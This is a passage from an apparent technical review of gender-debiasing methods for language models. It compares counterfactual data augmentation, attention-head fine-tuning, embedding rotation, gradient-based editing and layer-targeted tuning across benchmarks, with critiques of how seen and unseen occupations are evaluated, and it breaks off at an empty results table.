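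The results include no test on occupations or gendered words left out of training, so they can't show whether BERT would treat an occupation outside the list more neutrally, or whether training on "he" and "she" helps with "his" and "her". The second question would have been easy to answer because the models and test sentences already existed. Hossain and colleagues leave other gendered words, such as "father" and "mother", to future work.

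Two different changes in BERT could have produced the same scores. It may have lost its gender associations one occupation at a time, in which case an occupation that never appeared in the training text would keep most of its bias. Or it may have learned to give "he" and "she" similar probabilities everywhere. That would reduce bias for every occupation but make BERT worse at sentences like "My father said that ___ was tired", where the right pronoun is clear. According to Chen and colleagues, Zakizadeh and colleagues (2023) argue that most debiasing methods cause this kind of damage, so that models get a person's gender wrong even when the prompt states it. Hossain and colleagues didn't test for this damage.

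A smaller concern is that they used the bias score itself to track training and judge convergence. Without separate validation occupations, any training length they chose from those curves would have favored the test occupations.

### A corpus of natural sentences

Chintam and colleagues took their training text from a corpus called BUG. *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation* (Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky, 2021) introduced BUG to replace artificial test sentences with natural ones. Levy and colleagues wrote 14 grammatical patterns that link an occupation to a pronoun. One pattern matches sentences about an officer who distinguished "himself" or "herself". They searched Wikipedia, medical abstracts and Covid-19 research for matches and kept the 108,419 sentences that mention one of 183 occupations.

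The automatic search made some mistakes. In "A physician who respects her autonomy", for example, "her" refers to the patient. Human annotators judged 85% of a sample of about 1,700 sentences to be correct.

About 76% of the pronouns in BUG are male, so Levy and colleagues also published a balanced portion of 25,844 sentences. Half of these have male pronouns and half have female ones. Half are also stereotypical, meaning that the pronoun matches the gender that dominates the occupation, and half are anti-stereotypical. Together, these conditions balance the pronouns within each type of occupation. Let a and b be the numbers of male and female pronouns with male-dominated occupations, and c and d the same for female-dominated ones. Then

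a + c = b + d = a + d = b + c = 12,922

It follows that a = b and c = d, but only for each group of occupations as a whole. In the male-dominated group, most engineers could appear with "he" and most police officers with "she", and the conditions would still hold. Gender swapping is stricter because it balances every occupation separately.

Levy and colleagues also used BUG for debiasing, by training SpanBERT, a coreference model, on only the anti-stereotypical sentences. On the human-checked sentences, the gap in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical cases fell from 6.0 points to 2.9, while overall accuracy fell from 65.1% to 64.1%. They describe these test sentences as held out, but they report a training set of 29,900 sentences, which is about the number of anti-stereotypical sentences in all of BUG. Since the test sentences were sampled from BUG, the training set may have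 contained some of them.

### Finding the attention heads that carry gender

Chintam and colleagues wanted to change as little of GPT-2 as possible, so they first looked for the parts responsible for gendered predictions. They focused on attention heads, which move information from one token to another. When GPT-2 continues "The nurse said that", it makes its prediction at the word "that", so "nurse" can influence the next pronoun only through attention heads. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers.

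The basic technique replaces the output of one head and measures the effect:

1. Run the model on "The nurse said that" and record the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun ("he") divided by that of the stereotypical one ("she").
2. Run it on "The man said that" and save the output of every head.
3. Run the first sentence again, but replace one head's output with the saved one.
4. Compute the new ratio, divide it by the old one and subtract 1. Average the result over many sentences.

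As an invented example, if the replacement raises the ratio from 0.25 to 0.50, the head has an effect of 1. A head that carries no information about gender has an effect near zero. The sentences came from the Professions dataset, which combines 17 sentence patterns with 299 occupations.

Testing heads one at a time ignores how they work together, and testing every possible set of ten would take far too long. Chintam and colleagues therefore developed a method called DiffMask+, which searches for a good set by gradual adjustment. It gives each head a number m between 0 and 1 and mixes the two outputs:

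h' = (1 − m)h + m·h̃

Here h is the head's output for the original sentence and h̃ is its output for the sentence with "man" or "woman". The method adjusts all the values of m together to maximize the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun. It also penalizes using more than about ten heads and making large changes to the model's other predictions.

Chintam and colleagues compared the ten heads with the highest values to the heads selected by two existing methods. One method tests heads one at a time, and the other removes connections between components to see which ones matter. Five heads appeared in all three sets, and most of the selected heads were in the last layers.

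The replacement sentences use "man" and "woman", which are gendered by definition, so the search finds heads that carry gender information in general. The model may depend on the same heads to follow "my father" with "he", so it is important to check that it still handles legitimate uses of gender after fine-tuning.

### Small gains on three tests

Chintam and colleagues next trained different parts of GPT-2 on the balanced portion of BUG for at most 20 passes, stopping when predictions on a validation set no longer improved. Unlike Hossain and colleagues, they did not use a bias score to monitor training. They then measured how often the model preferred the stereotypical option on a revised version of CrowS-Pairs, the easier type of WinoBias sentence and the Professions dataset. The original model did so in 58%, 63% and 84% of cases, respectively.

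The first three columns of results show the percentage improvement over those scores, averaged over five runs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the original model at the 5% level. The last column gives perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts ordinary text less well.

| Part of GPT-2 trained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
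| None | – | – | – | 23.69 |
| Whole model | −1.4 | +4.6* | +2.3 | 34.16 |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2 | +4.2* | +3.2* | 26.67 |
| Ten random heads | −0.2 | +1.9 | +1.3 | 27.72 |
| Ten heads chosen by DiffMask+ | +4.8* | +0.9 | +2.9* | 27.84 |

A neutral model would score 50%, not zero, so the gains are larger than they look from the percentages. On CrowS-Pairs, fine-tuning the DiffMask+ heads lowered the score from 58% to 55%, which removes about a third of the excess over 50%. On WinoBias, fine-tuning the whole model removed roughly a quarter of the excess. On the Professions dataset, though, GPT-2 still chose the stereotypical pronoun in 81% of cases even in the best result.

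The asterisks show that repeated training runs moved the score in a consistent direction on the same test sentences, but not that new sentences would give the same result. Three percentage points on the original CrowS-Pairs correspond to about eight of its 262 gender pairs.

None of the three tests came from BUG, but two of them are still related to the training. Levy and colleagues based BUG's grammatical patterns on sentences from WinoBias and Winogender, so BUG resembles WinoBias in structure. Chintam and colleagues chose the heads with the Professions dataset and then also tested on it. CrowS-Pairs is the most independent of the three, since it covers many gender stereotypes that have nothing to do with occupations.

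Fine-tuning the whole model produced a significant gain on WinoBias but none on CrowS-Pairs, while fine-tuning only the DiffMask+ heads produced a gain on CrowS-Pairs and almost none on WinoBias. The first result is what one would expect if the benefit were limited to familiar kinds of sentences, but the second is not. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the datasets measure different forms of bias, some implicit and some explicit, which may depend on different parts of the model.

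### Perplexity and other costs

For a text of m predicted tokens, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) gives the formula for perplexity as

perplexity = exp( −(1/m) Σ_t ln P(x_t | all earlier tokens) )

The formula averages the log probability that the model gave to each actual next token, then turns the result into a positive number. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 1/20, its perplexity would be 20, the same as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options.

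Fine-tuning all of GPT-2 raised its perplexity on Wikipedia articles by 44%, from 23.69 to 34.16. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token fell from 4.2% to 2.9%. When only the DiffMask+ heads were fine-tuned, it fell to 3.6%. Fine-tuning ten random heads instead had almost the same effect on perplexity but did not significantly reduce bias, so the choice of heads seems to matter.

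The DiffMask+ version was 95% accurate both before and after training on a test of whether a pronoun agrees with the gender of the person it refers to. This is some evidence that training the chosen heads did not remove the model's ability to use gender when the text calls for it.

Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, found an even larger decline in language modeling performance. When they fine-tuned all of GPT-2's parameters on gender-swapped Wikipedia text, its perplexity rose from 29.67 to 81.78. They also used the same text to train adapters, which are small modules added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. With adapters, perplexity rose only to 35.26, and the stereotype score on CrowS-Pairs improved more than with full fine-tuning.

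Part of the damage comes from training on a narrow selection of text, whether or not it is gender-balanced. Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They trained one copy on Wikipedia sentences about occupations and their gender-swapped versions, and another on the same selection, unbalanced. They evaluated both on GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks.

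| Model | GLUE average | Grammar judgments (CoLA) | Movie reviews (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RoBERTa | 86.5 | 64.1 | 95.4 |
| Further training, unbalanced text | 81.4 | 40.2 | 95.0 |
| Further training, balanced text | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.7 |

The unbalanced text alone accounts for 5.1 of the 6.3 points lost. Fatemi and colleagues halved the loss by freezing the model and training only new word vectors for 303 occupations. Other occupations keep their old vectors, so the method does not help with them.

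The last column of the table matters for Hossain and colleagues, because SST-2 was the only task on which they checked for damage. It asks whether a sentence from a movie review is positive or negative. RoBERTa's score on it barely moved even when the grammar score fell by 25 points. The accuracy of the debiased BERT models also stayed within one percentage point of the original. (Their table gives 98.06% for one version of DistilBERT, but the reported p-value fits 90.86%, so two digits have probably changed places.)

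A stable SST-2 score is therefore weak evidence that the models kept their other abilities. BERT may still have kept more of them than RoBERTa did. When Fatemi and colleagues gave BERT a shorter round of the same kind of fine-tuning, its GLUE average fell by only 0.7 points. But they used far more varied text than Hossain and colleagues, who made 200 passes over a few thousand news sentences and did not report a measure comparable to perplexity.

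### Why the two results can't be compared directly

*Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning and CDA also did worse than expected on models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and attributes this mainly to differences between the training and test data. The same explanation might account for the gap between the 94% reduction in BERT and the small changes in GPT-2, but the two experiments weren't designed to test it.

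Weakening a preference lowers the mean absolute log ratio but doesn't change the stereotype score unless the preference reverses. GPT-2's preferences could therefore have become much weaker even though its stereotype score changed little on the Professions dataset. Chintam and colleagues didn't report log ratios, so we can't tell whether this happened.

Results for a single model can also vary widely with the measure. Fatemi and colleagues calculated the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" for 303 occupations. In BERT, further training reduced its average size from 0.44 to 0.16. Yet the model's accuracy on Winogender only moved from 50% to 50.7%. (With two possible answers, 50% is what guessing would produce, so this benchmark may have been too hard for the model to reveal much about bias.)

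BERT and GPT-2 also differ. Xie and Lukasiewicz provide a useful comparison because they trained both models on the same swapped text and gave them the same tests. Full fine-tuning affected the stereotype scores as follows.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs before | CrowS-Pairs after | StereoSet before | StereoSet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.3 | 56.1 | 60.3 | 56.4 |
| GPT-2 | 56.9 | 55.9 | 62.7 | 61.9 |

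BERT and GPT-2 each improved by about one point on CrowS-Pairs, and neither change was statistically significant. BERT is therefore not always much easier to debias than GPT-2, and the choice of measure probably explains part of the gap between the two main experiments. But on StereoSet, BERT improved by almost four points and GPT-2 by less than one, so the choice of model may also contribute to the gap.

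The training text also differs. Hossain and colleagues balanced each occupation exactly, while BUG balances only whole groups of occupations. Some occupations in BUG may still lean heavily toward one pronoun, and about 15% of its sentences probably link a pronoun to the wrong person. Hossain and colleagues also trained for 200 passes, compared with at most 20 on BUG. Any of these differences could make debiasing GPT-2 less effective, even on occupations that appear in BUG.

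### An experiment that would isolate occupation overlap

To measure the effect of overlap, an experiment would have to change only which occupations appear in training and keep the model, corpus and measure the same. It could split Hossain and colleagues' 60 occupations into two halves with similar initial biases and similar numbers of news sentences. One copy of BERT would be trained on swapped sentences about the first half, and another on the same number of swapped sentences about the second half. Both would then be tested on all 60 occupations, so each occupation would have one score from a model that had seen it in training and one from a model that had not.

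For occupation j, let b_j be the absolute value of its average log ratio before debiasing, s_j the value after training that included the occupation, and u_j the value after training that left it out. The share of the improvement that carries over to unseen occupations is

share = Σ_j (b_j − u_j) / Σ_j (b_j − s_j)

If the averages were 1.27 before training and, after it, 0.08 for seen occupations and 0.60 for unseen ones (the last figure is invented), the reduction for unseen occupations would be 0.67, or 56% of the 1.19 reduction for seen ones. A share near 100% would mean that the overlap in occupations made little difference to the original result, and a share near zero would mean that the debiasing was specific to the occupations in the training text.

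"Doctor", "physician" and "surgeon" are all on the list and would need to be in the same half of the split, because otherwise the model would train on near-synonyms of its test words. Sentences that mention occupations from both halves would have to be removed. If "nurse" is in one half, the plural "nurses" would also have to be removed from the other half's training text. Repeating the experiment with several splits would show how much the result depends on the particular occupations.

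Two more models would help explain the result. The first would be trained on the same sentences without gender swapping, to measure the effect of extra training on news text. The second would be trained on swapped sentences that mention none of the 60 occupations. If the second model also became neutral, it would probably have learned to treat "he" and "she" alike everywhere, and testing it on sentences about fathers and queens would show whether it had lost useful gender information.

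Work on models that process both images and text offers a partial precedent. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) divided occupations into equal training and test halves and evaluated each debiasing method only on the test half, so overlap between training and test occupations could not inflate the result. But without scores for the training half, one can't calculate how much of the improvement carries over to occupations not used in training.

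The same design would work for GPT-2 and BUG. The data files for *A Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation* (Levy, 2021) include an occupation label for each sentence, so removing half of the occupations would be simple. The remaining sentences would need gender-swapped copies to balance each occupation, and the test would need to report log ratios alongside stereotype scores. The results for BERT and GPT-2 would then be on the same scale.

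## Tests on words, names and occupations left out of training

Every debiasing method starts from a limited set of words, such as a swap list or a few dozen occupations, but people use the debiased model with many other words. One way to check those other words is to test whether a classifier can still recover the gender leaning each word had before debiasing. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) did this for two sets of debiased word vectors.

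### Recovering gender from debiased vectors

One set of word embeddings came from Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, which removes the gender direction from neutral words. The other, GN-GloVe, was trained to concentrate gender information in a single coordinate, which users can then drop. Both methods define a word's bias as its projection on the gender direction, w·(he − she), and greatly reduce it.

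Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". They used the vectors from before debiasing to pick the 5,000 most biased of the remaining words, half leaning male and half female. They trained a classifier to predict the leaning of 1,000 of these words from their debiased vectors and tested it on the other 4,000, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also used an algorithm to sort the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without gender labels, and counted how many of each occupation's nearest neighbors were words that had leaned male before debiasing.

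| Test | Direction removed: before | Direction removed: after | GN-GloVe: before | GN-GloVe: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy on 4,000 words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Match between clusters and gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation between an occupation's original bias and its number of male-leaning neighbors | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

For GN-GloVe, "before" refers to ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text.

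The bias survives because removing one direction barely changes how similar neutral words are to each other. Let a and b be the vectors of two words, v the gender direction, all of length 1, and a' and b' the cleaned vectors. Then

a·b = a'·b' + (a·v)(b·v)

The treatment removes only the last term, the product of the two words' projections onto the gender direction. If "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60 and each projects 0.20 onto that direction (invented figures), the last term is 0.04. Removing it lowers the similarity to 0.56, or 0.58 after both vectors are rescaled to length 1. "Nurse" is now equally far from "he" and "she" but still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", so a classifier trained on the former gender leaning of "receptionist" can predict that of "nurse".

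The classifier was not trained on the 4,000 test words, but the debiasing methods had already treated them. The result therefore shows that a word can pass the methods' own test and still carry gender information, not that the methods work worse on words outside their lists.

Some of the recovered information also reflects subject matter rather than stereotype. The most female-leaning words included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and the most male-leaning ones included "teammates" and "knee surgery". Such words would probably be in different regions even if the vectors contained no stereotypes. The correlations for occupations are harder to explain this way.

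Gonen and Goldberg also ran the same kind of association tests as Hall Maudslay and colleagues, comparing career with family, mathematics with the arts, and science with the arts. They used first names to represent gender because the debiasing methods already handle words like "girl" and "her" well. All three tests gave statistically significant results for both methods, but the reported p-values don't show how large the remaining differences were.

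These tests measure encoded bias, the associations in a model's internal vectors, rather than expressed bias, which appears in its output. Gonen and Goldberg argue that encoded bias matters because a classifier trained on biased hiring decisions could still use it to favor men's résumés.

### Separate occupation lists

*OSCAR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020) used separate sets of occupations for debiasing and testing. Its method, OSCaR, is an alternative to deleting the gender direction, a step that also removes legitimate information. After such a deletion, the probability a model gave that "A matriarch sold a watch" implies "A woman sold a watch" fell from 97% to 16%.

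OSCaR uses a gender direction, taken from "he" and "she", and an occupation direction, taken from a short list of jobs. If the two are not perpendicular, occupations as a group lean toward one gender. The method keeps one direction fixed and rotates the other until they are perpendicular. If θ is the angle between them, a vector that lies between them at an angle φ from the fixed direction turns by

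(90° − θ) · φ/θ

If the two directions are 70° apart, the one that moves turns by 20° and a vector halfway between them turns by 10°. Everything outside the plane of the two directions stays the same.

Dev and colleagues tested the result on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. "The doctor bought a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "The woman bought a bagel", so the right answer is "neutral". They generated about 1.9 million such pairs, with occupations they had not used to find the occupation direction. They also tested whether the model still recognized valid implications, on a second set of pairs such as "The lady bought a bagel" and "The woman bought a bagel". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a small network with GloVe vectors and for RoBERTa, where they treated only the input vectors.

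| Treatment | GloVe: neutral pairs | GloVe: valid implications | RoBERTa: neutral pairs | RoBERTa: valid implications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 96.7 | 32.1 | 98.4 |
| Direction removed from every word | 39.7 | 86.5 | 41.8 | 99.7 |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | 32.7 | 89.1 | 35.6 | 98.6 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 53.9 | 79.3 | 44.0 | 97.1 |
| OSCaR | 41.4 | 91.1 | 58.8 | 99.0 |

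OSCaR raised RoBERTa's share of correct neutral answers by almost 27 percentage points on occupations outside OSCaR's list. Dev and colleagues don't report scores for the listed occupations, so it is unknown how much weaker the effect was on the unlisted ones.

The size of the gain also depended heavily on the test. On an association test that compares GloVe vectors directly, OSCaR reduced the effect size by 87%, from 1.768 to 0.235. On the inference task, the same vectors eliminated only about a sixth of the wrong answers. Both tests used occupations outside the list, so unfamiliar occupations can't explain the difference.

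The rival methods had an advantage in these comparisons. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method and iterative nullspace projection both need long lists of gendered words, and some of those words also appeared in the tests. Dev and colleagues allowed this overlap, which did not include occupations, because the methods' inventors recommend these lists.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' method protects a list of gendered words so that they keep their meaning. Another test by Dev and colleagues shows what can happen to words left off the list. It measured how strongly words like "boy" and "sister" were still associated with other words of the same gender after debiasing. For ordinary gendered words such as "gentleman", the score fell only from 1.856 to 1.554. For 700 male and 700 female first names, most of which the method doesn't protect, it fell from 1.874 to 0.822. OSCaR, which has no protected list,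 scored 1.396 for the gendered words and 1.543 for the names. Random word sets gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.33, so the loss for names is probably real.

### A gender feature learned from gradients

*GRADIEND* provides some evidence that a change to a model's weights can affect new names in the same way as the names used in training. Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, start from gradients. A gradient contains one number for each of the model's parameters, which indicates how a small change to that parameter would affect the prediction error. Ordinary training uses gradients to adjust the model, but here a second, much simpler network learns from them:

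1. Hide the pronoun in a sentence where a first name determines it, such as "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could".
2. Compute the gradient for the expected pronoun, "she", and the gradient for "he". Call them g₊ and g₋.
3. Subtract one from the other. Both gradients contain adjustments that have nothing to do with gender, and these largely cancel.
4. Train the second network to predict the difference g₊ − g₋ from g₊ alone, while forcing all the information through a single number h:

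h = tanh(a·g₊ + b)

predicted difference = h·c + d

Here a, c and d are lists of learned numbers, each with one entry for each model parameter being changed, and b is a single learned number. The tanh function keeps h between −1 and 1. Because h is the only input to the second half of the network, it has to capture whatever distinguishes the two kinds of sentence. In most of the trained networks, h was near one end of its range for female pronouns and near the other end for male pronouns.

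To debias the model, Drechsel and Herbold choose a value of h and a step size α and change the original weights W once:

W' = W + α(h·c + d)

They try 15 values of h and 16 of α, which gives 240 versions of the model, and keep the one with the highest balance score. The score uses sentences such as "My friend, ___, loves taking care of babies". If F and M are the total probabilities of female and male names in the blank, then

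balance score = L × average of (1 − |F − M|)(F + M)

where L measures general language modeling. The first factor inside the average rewards equal probabilities, and the second prevents a model from scoring well by making all names improbable.

### Results on new names

For the training sentences, Drechsel and Herbold collected 1,398 first names that belong to one gender and have no other common meaning. They used 85% for training, 5% for validation and 10%, or about 140 names, for testing. They asked BERT-base, BERT-large, DistilBERT and RoBERTa to complete sentences of the form "Is Alice a 'woman' or a 'man'? Alice is a ___", with the two nouns in both orders. They found similar average probabilities of "woman" and "man" for training names and test names.

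This is a real split, and the test also switches from "he" and "she" to "man" and "woman". But the test is a poor measure of stereotyping. It has equal numbers of male and female names, so a model that assigned every name its usual gender would give "woman" and "man" equal average probabilities. So would a model that ignored the names. Equal averages only mean the model has no overall lean toward one gender. The questions also don't mention occupations.

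The test names weren't completely new either. The balance score uses every single-token name in a larger collection that includes the test names, so those names could influence which of the 240 versions Drechsel and Herbold kept. This probably made little difference, because they were choosing only two numbers.

The single number h also varied with gender for some words outside its training. When Drechsel and Herbold hid "woman", "mother", "daughter" or their male counterparts in Wikipedia articles, the networks built on BERT and DistilBERT still separated the genders, though less clearly than for "she" and "he". The RoBERTa network detected gender in little besides the two pronouns, and the GPT-2 and Llama networks separated the genders only weakly. These tests measured gender detection, which doesn't guarantee that the debiasing extends to the same words.

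The gains on independent benchmarks were modest. BERT-base's stereotype score on StereoSet fell from 61.2% to 60.5%, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points on each figure. Drechsel and Herbold also ranked the methods on StereoSet and on an association test for sentence vectors, with 0 for the worst method and 1 for the best. Averaged over seven models, GRADIEND scored 0.46 and iterative nullspace projection 0.67. The two methods combined scored 0.88, the best result, while the original models scored 0.17. CDA's average was 0.44, but it covered only the five models that weren't versions of Llama. Ranks don't measure the size of an improvement, so the combination could rank first without removing much bias.

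Drechsel and Herbold used the same technique to intentionally make another version of BERT-base favor women, and its results are a reason to distrust the benchmark. In sentences like the one about babies, this version gave female names a total probability of 94.8% and male names 3.4%. Yet its stereotype score was 59.0%, closer to the ideal 50% than the debiased version's 60.5%. The margins of error overlap, so the order could be due to chance. The stereotype score isn't designed to detect an overall lean toward one gender.

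The results for a newer model are also hard to interpret. Before debiasing, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B gave female names a total probability of 39.7% and male names 39.9%. The version that Drechsel and Herbold selected as debiased gave them 14.7% and 58.7%. The balance score still rose, from 0.021 to 0.035, because it compares the two genders within each sentence, and equal averages across sentences can hide opposite stereotypes. A model that uses male names more evenly across sentences may be less stereotyped, but most people would still call a four-to-one preference for male names biased.

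In one of three training runs on BERT-base, h did not separate the genders at all, so Drechsel and Herbold train three networks for each model and keep the best.

### Words made of several tokens

Like many bias tests, GRADIEND leaves out answers that split into several tokens. This matters most when the answer is an occupation or name. A test with a single blank can't use "phlebotomist" as the answer to "She works as a ___" if the model splits the word into several tokens. The occupation can have any number of tokens in "___ is a phlebotomist", because the model only has to predict "he" or "she".

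Tests restricted to single-token words tend to leave out rare words, because tokenizers usually keep frequent words whole and split the others. Rare occupations are also less likely to appear in the debiasing text, so these tests can miss the occupations where there is most reason to doubt that the debiasing worked.

Splitting also affects training, because a split word has no vector of its own. Balanced sentences about it change the vectors of its pieces, which other words share. This could weaken the effect, but it could also spread it to other words. For example, if a German model has a separate token for the feminine ending "-in", training on some feminine occupations might make others more probable too.

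In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) tested how much splitting words into subword tokens matters in translation from English to German, Spanish and Hebrew. Native speakers translated 40 occupations into masculine and feminine forms. The feminine forms usually had more tokens, but the difference was smaller in Spanish, where the feminine often replaces an ending instead of adding one.

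The translation models were less accurate with forms that split into more tokens, but those forms were also rarer. In a German sample, masculine forms of these occupations appeared nearly ten times as often as feminine ones. Once Eluz and colleagues took frequency into account, they found no significant relationship between the number of tokens and accuracy in any of the three languages (p = 0.78, 0.62 and 0.39). With only 45 to 67 pairs of forms per language, they could have missed a small effect.

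They then fine-tuned the OpusMT translation models on sentences such as "She is the doctor", with equal numbers of "he" and "she". They changed only the embedding layer, which holds the token vectors, and trained for three passes, which took about ten minutes. In a second version, they also added all the occupation forms to the vocabulary as whole tokens. They tested the models on WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences in which a pronoun usually reveals a person's gender, so the translation needs the matching form of the occupation. The table compares the original models with the second version.

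| Measure | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gender (%) | 62.2 → 67.8 | 56.3 → 58.0 | 52.1 → 52.4 |
| Advantage of masculine over feminine forms | 9.6 → 1.1 | 16.4 → 14.0 | 12.3 → 10.4 |
| Advantage of stereotypical over anti-stereotypical forms | 12.5 → 21.7 | 16.7 → 18.2 | 40.4 → 40.7 |
| Translation quality (BLEU) | 31.4 → 29.1 | 42.8 → 38.3 | 36.0 → 35.1 |

The two advantages are differences in F1 points. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Eluz and colleagues report that training the embedding layer alone also improved gender accuracy and reduced the advantage of masculine forms, while translation quality stayed about the same. Adding whole tokens narrowed the German gap only slightly further and lowered BLEU by more than two points. In Hebrew, both bias measures were worse with the added tokens than with embedding training alone. Training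 on balanced sentences seems to have mattered more than changing the tokenizer.

Training the embeddings alone increased the advantage of stereotypical forms in German and Spanish and reduced it only slightly in Hebrew, possibly because the training made feminine forms more probable mainly for occupations that the model already associated with women. The occupations in the balanced sentences came from WinoMT itself, so unfamiliar occupations can't explain these results.

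Word frequency doesn't always explain a model's gender preferences this well. Gadhia found a female-token surplus of only 7.7% in the text used to fine-tune OLMo 3, which is too small to explain the size of the gender differences in the models' stories.

### Occupations in LFTF's training and test sets

A separate test set can still contain the occupations used in training. In *LFTF*, a method for larger models, Qin, Ding and colleagues (2025) combined 262 occupations with nine sentence openings of the form "The nurse smiled because" and measured the average absolute difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They divided the resulting 2,358 prompts into 943 for training, 471 for development and 944 for testing.

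Qin and colleagues don't say that they put different occupations in the training and test sets, and they can't have kept all nine prompts for each occupation together, because the size of every set would then be a multiple of nine, and none is. In a random division, an occupation would be missing from the training set only if all nine of its prompts went to the other two sets. The probability of this is about 0.6⁹, or 1%, so probably only two or three of the 262 occupations would be new in the test. The nine openings also appear to be shared between the sets, so the test would consist mostly of new combinations of occupations and openings that were already in the training set.

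LFTF (Locating First and Then Fine-Tuning) trains only one of the model's layers. Qin and colleagues choose the layer that most changes the model's internal vectors on the gender prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, this was the last layer. They don't measure these changes on prompts unrelated to gender, so the results can't show that the chosen layer has a special role in gender bias.

They then train this layer to make both pronouns probable. Their printed loss is P(he) + P(she), but minimizing that would make the model avoid both pronouns. The results fit a different loss better:

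loss = −ln P(he) − ln P(she)

This is lowest when "he" and "she" each have a probability of exactly one half. In an example with "nurse", Llama 3 8B's probability for "he" rose from 4.8% to 50.1%, while its probability for "she" went from 50.2% to 49.8%. This removed the preference for "she", but it also left almost no probability for any other continuation, including "they".

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the test prompts. The last column is based on other sentences that contain "his" or "her" and are about the same occupations. It gives the probability of the matching pronoun minus the probability of the other one, so a higher number is better.

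| Version | Difference between "he" and "she" | Use of gender hints |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.331 | 0.532 |
| All parameters trained | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| LFTF | 0.096 | 0.670 |

Training all the parameters almost eliminated the difference between the pronouns, but the model also stopped using explicit information about gender. The BERT study with 60 occupations included no test for this kind of damage. LFTF reduced the difference by 71% and avoided this problem in Qwen. Its higher score for gender hints may partly reflect the training loss, though, because a model that gives more probability to pronouns overall can also have a larger gap between the right pronoun and the wrong one. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 50.2% to 36.9% after LFTF.

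Few studies that change a model's weights report results separately for seen and unseen occupations. The BERT study tested only occupations from its training text, Dev and colleagues tested only occupations outside their list, and LFTF's single average covers almost entirely occupations seen in training. (A later section describes a test of unseen occupations that uses example prompts and leaves the weights unchanged.) LFTF's existing data could be split by occupation. Assigning 105 occupations to training, 52 to development and 105 to testing would give sets of 945, 468 and 945 prompts, almost exactly the sizes that Qin and colleagues used. Scoring the training occupations on openings kept out of training would then allow a comparison between seen and unseen occupations.

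## Five debiasing methods compared on three benchmarks

Debiasing methods are hard to compare because most researchers chose their own model, training text and test. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) removed much of this variation in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* by applying five methods to the same models and scoring the results on three benchmarks, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and SEAT. None of the methods used benchmark sentences for training, so a method that really weakened a model's gender associations should do well on all three.

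### How the methods work

Two of the methods, CDA and dropout, train the model further on Wikipedia. CDA adds gender-swapped sentences to the text. Dropout leaves the text unchanged, so it needs no list of gendered words, and switches off more of the model's internal values at random during training. Webster and colleagues, who proposed dropout for debiasing, suggested that this keeps a model from learning unwanted associations between words.

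SentenceDebias and iterative nullspace projection (INLP) edit the model's internal vectors. SentenceDebias takes pairs of sentences that differ only in a gendered word, finds the few directions along which their vectors vary most, and subtracts each vector's component along those directions. INLP trains a classifier to predict whether a sentence contains male words, female words or neither. It then removes the information the classifier used, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats.

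Self-Debias changes only the output. It runs the model a second time with an added prompt, such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender". If a word becomes more probable after this prompt, the method lowers its probability in the ordinary output.

### The SEAT effect size

SEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, measures encoded bias. It puts single words into bland sentences such as "This is a nurse" and compares the vectors that the model produces. Let A and B be sets of male and female sentences, and let X and Y be sets about two topics, such as career and family. The association of a topic sentence w with the male set is

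s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors. The effect size is

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Meade and colleagues print the denominator with the topic and gender sets swapped, probably by mistake. A d of zero means that neither topic leans more toward one gender than the other topic does. When the topic sets are the same size, d ranges from −2 to 2.

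Suppose two career sentences have associations of 0.03 and 0.05, and two family sentences have −0.02 and −0.04 (invented figures). The averages differ by 0.07 and the standard deviation of all four is 0.036, so the effect size d is about 1.9. If debiasing shrank all four associations to a tenth of their size, d would still be 1.9, because the difference and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

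### Gender results for BERT and GPT-2

The SEAT column below averages the absolute effect sizes of six gender tests. The StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs columns give stereotype scores, for which 50% is ideal. Self-Debias has no SEAT score because it doesn't change the model's vectors. BERT's perplexity is calculated with a version of the measure adapted for masked models, so it isn't comparable with the other model's.

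| Model and method | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity | Language modeling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
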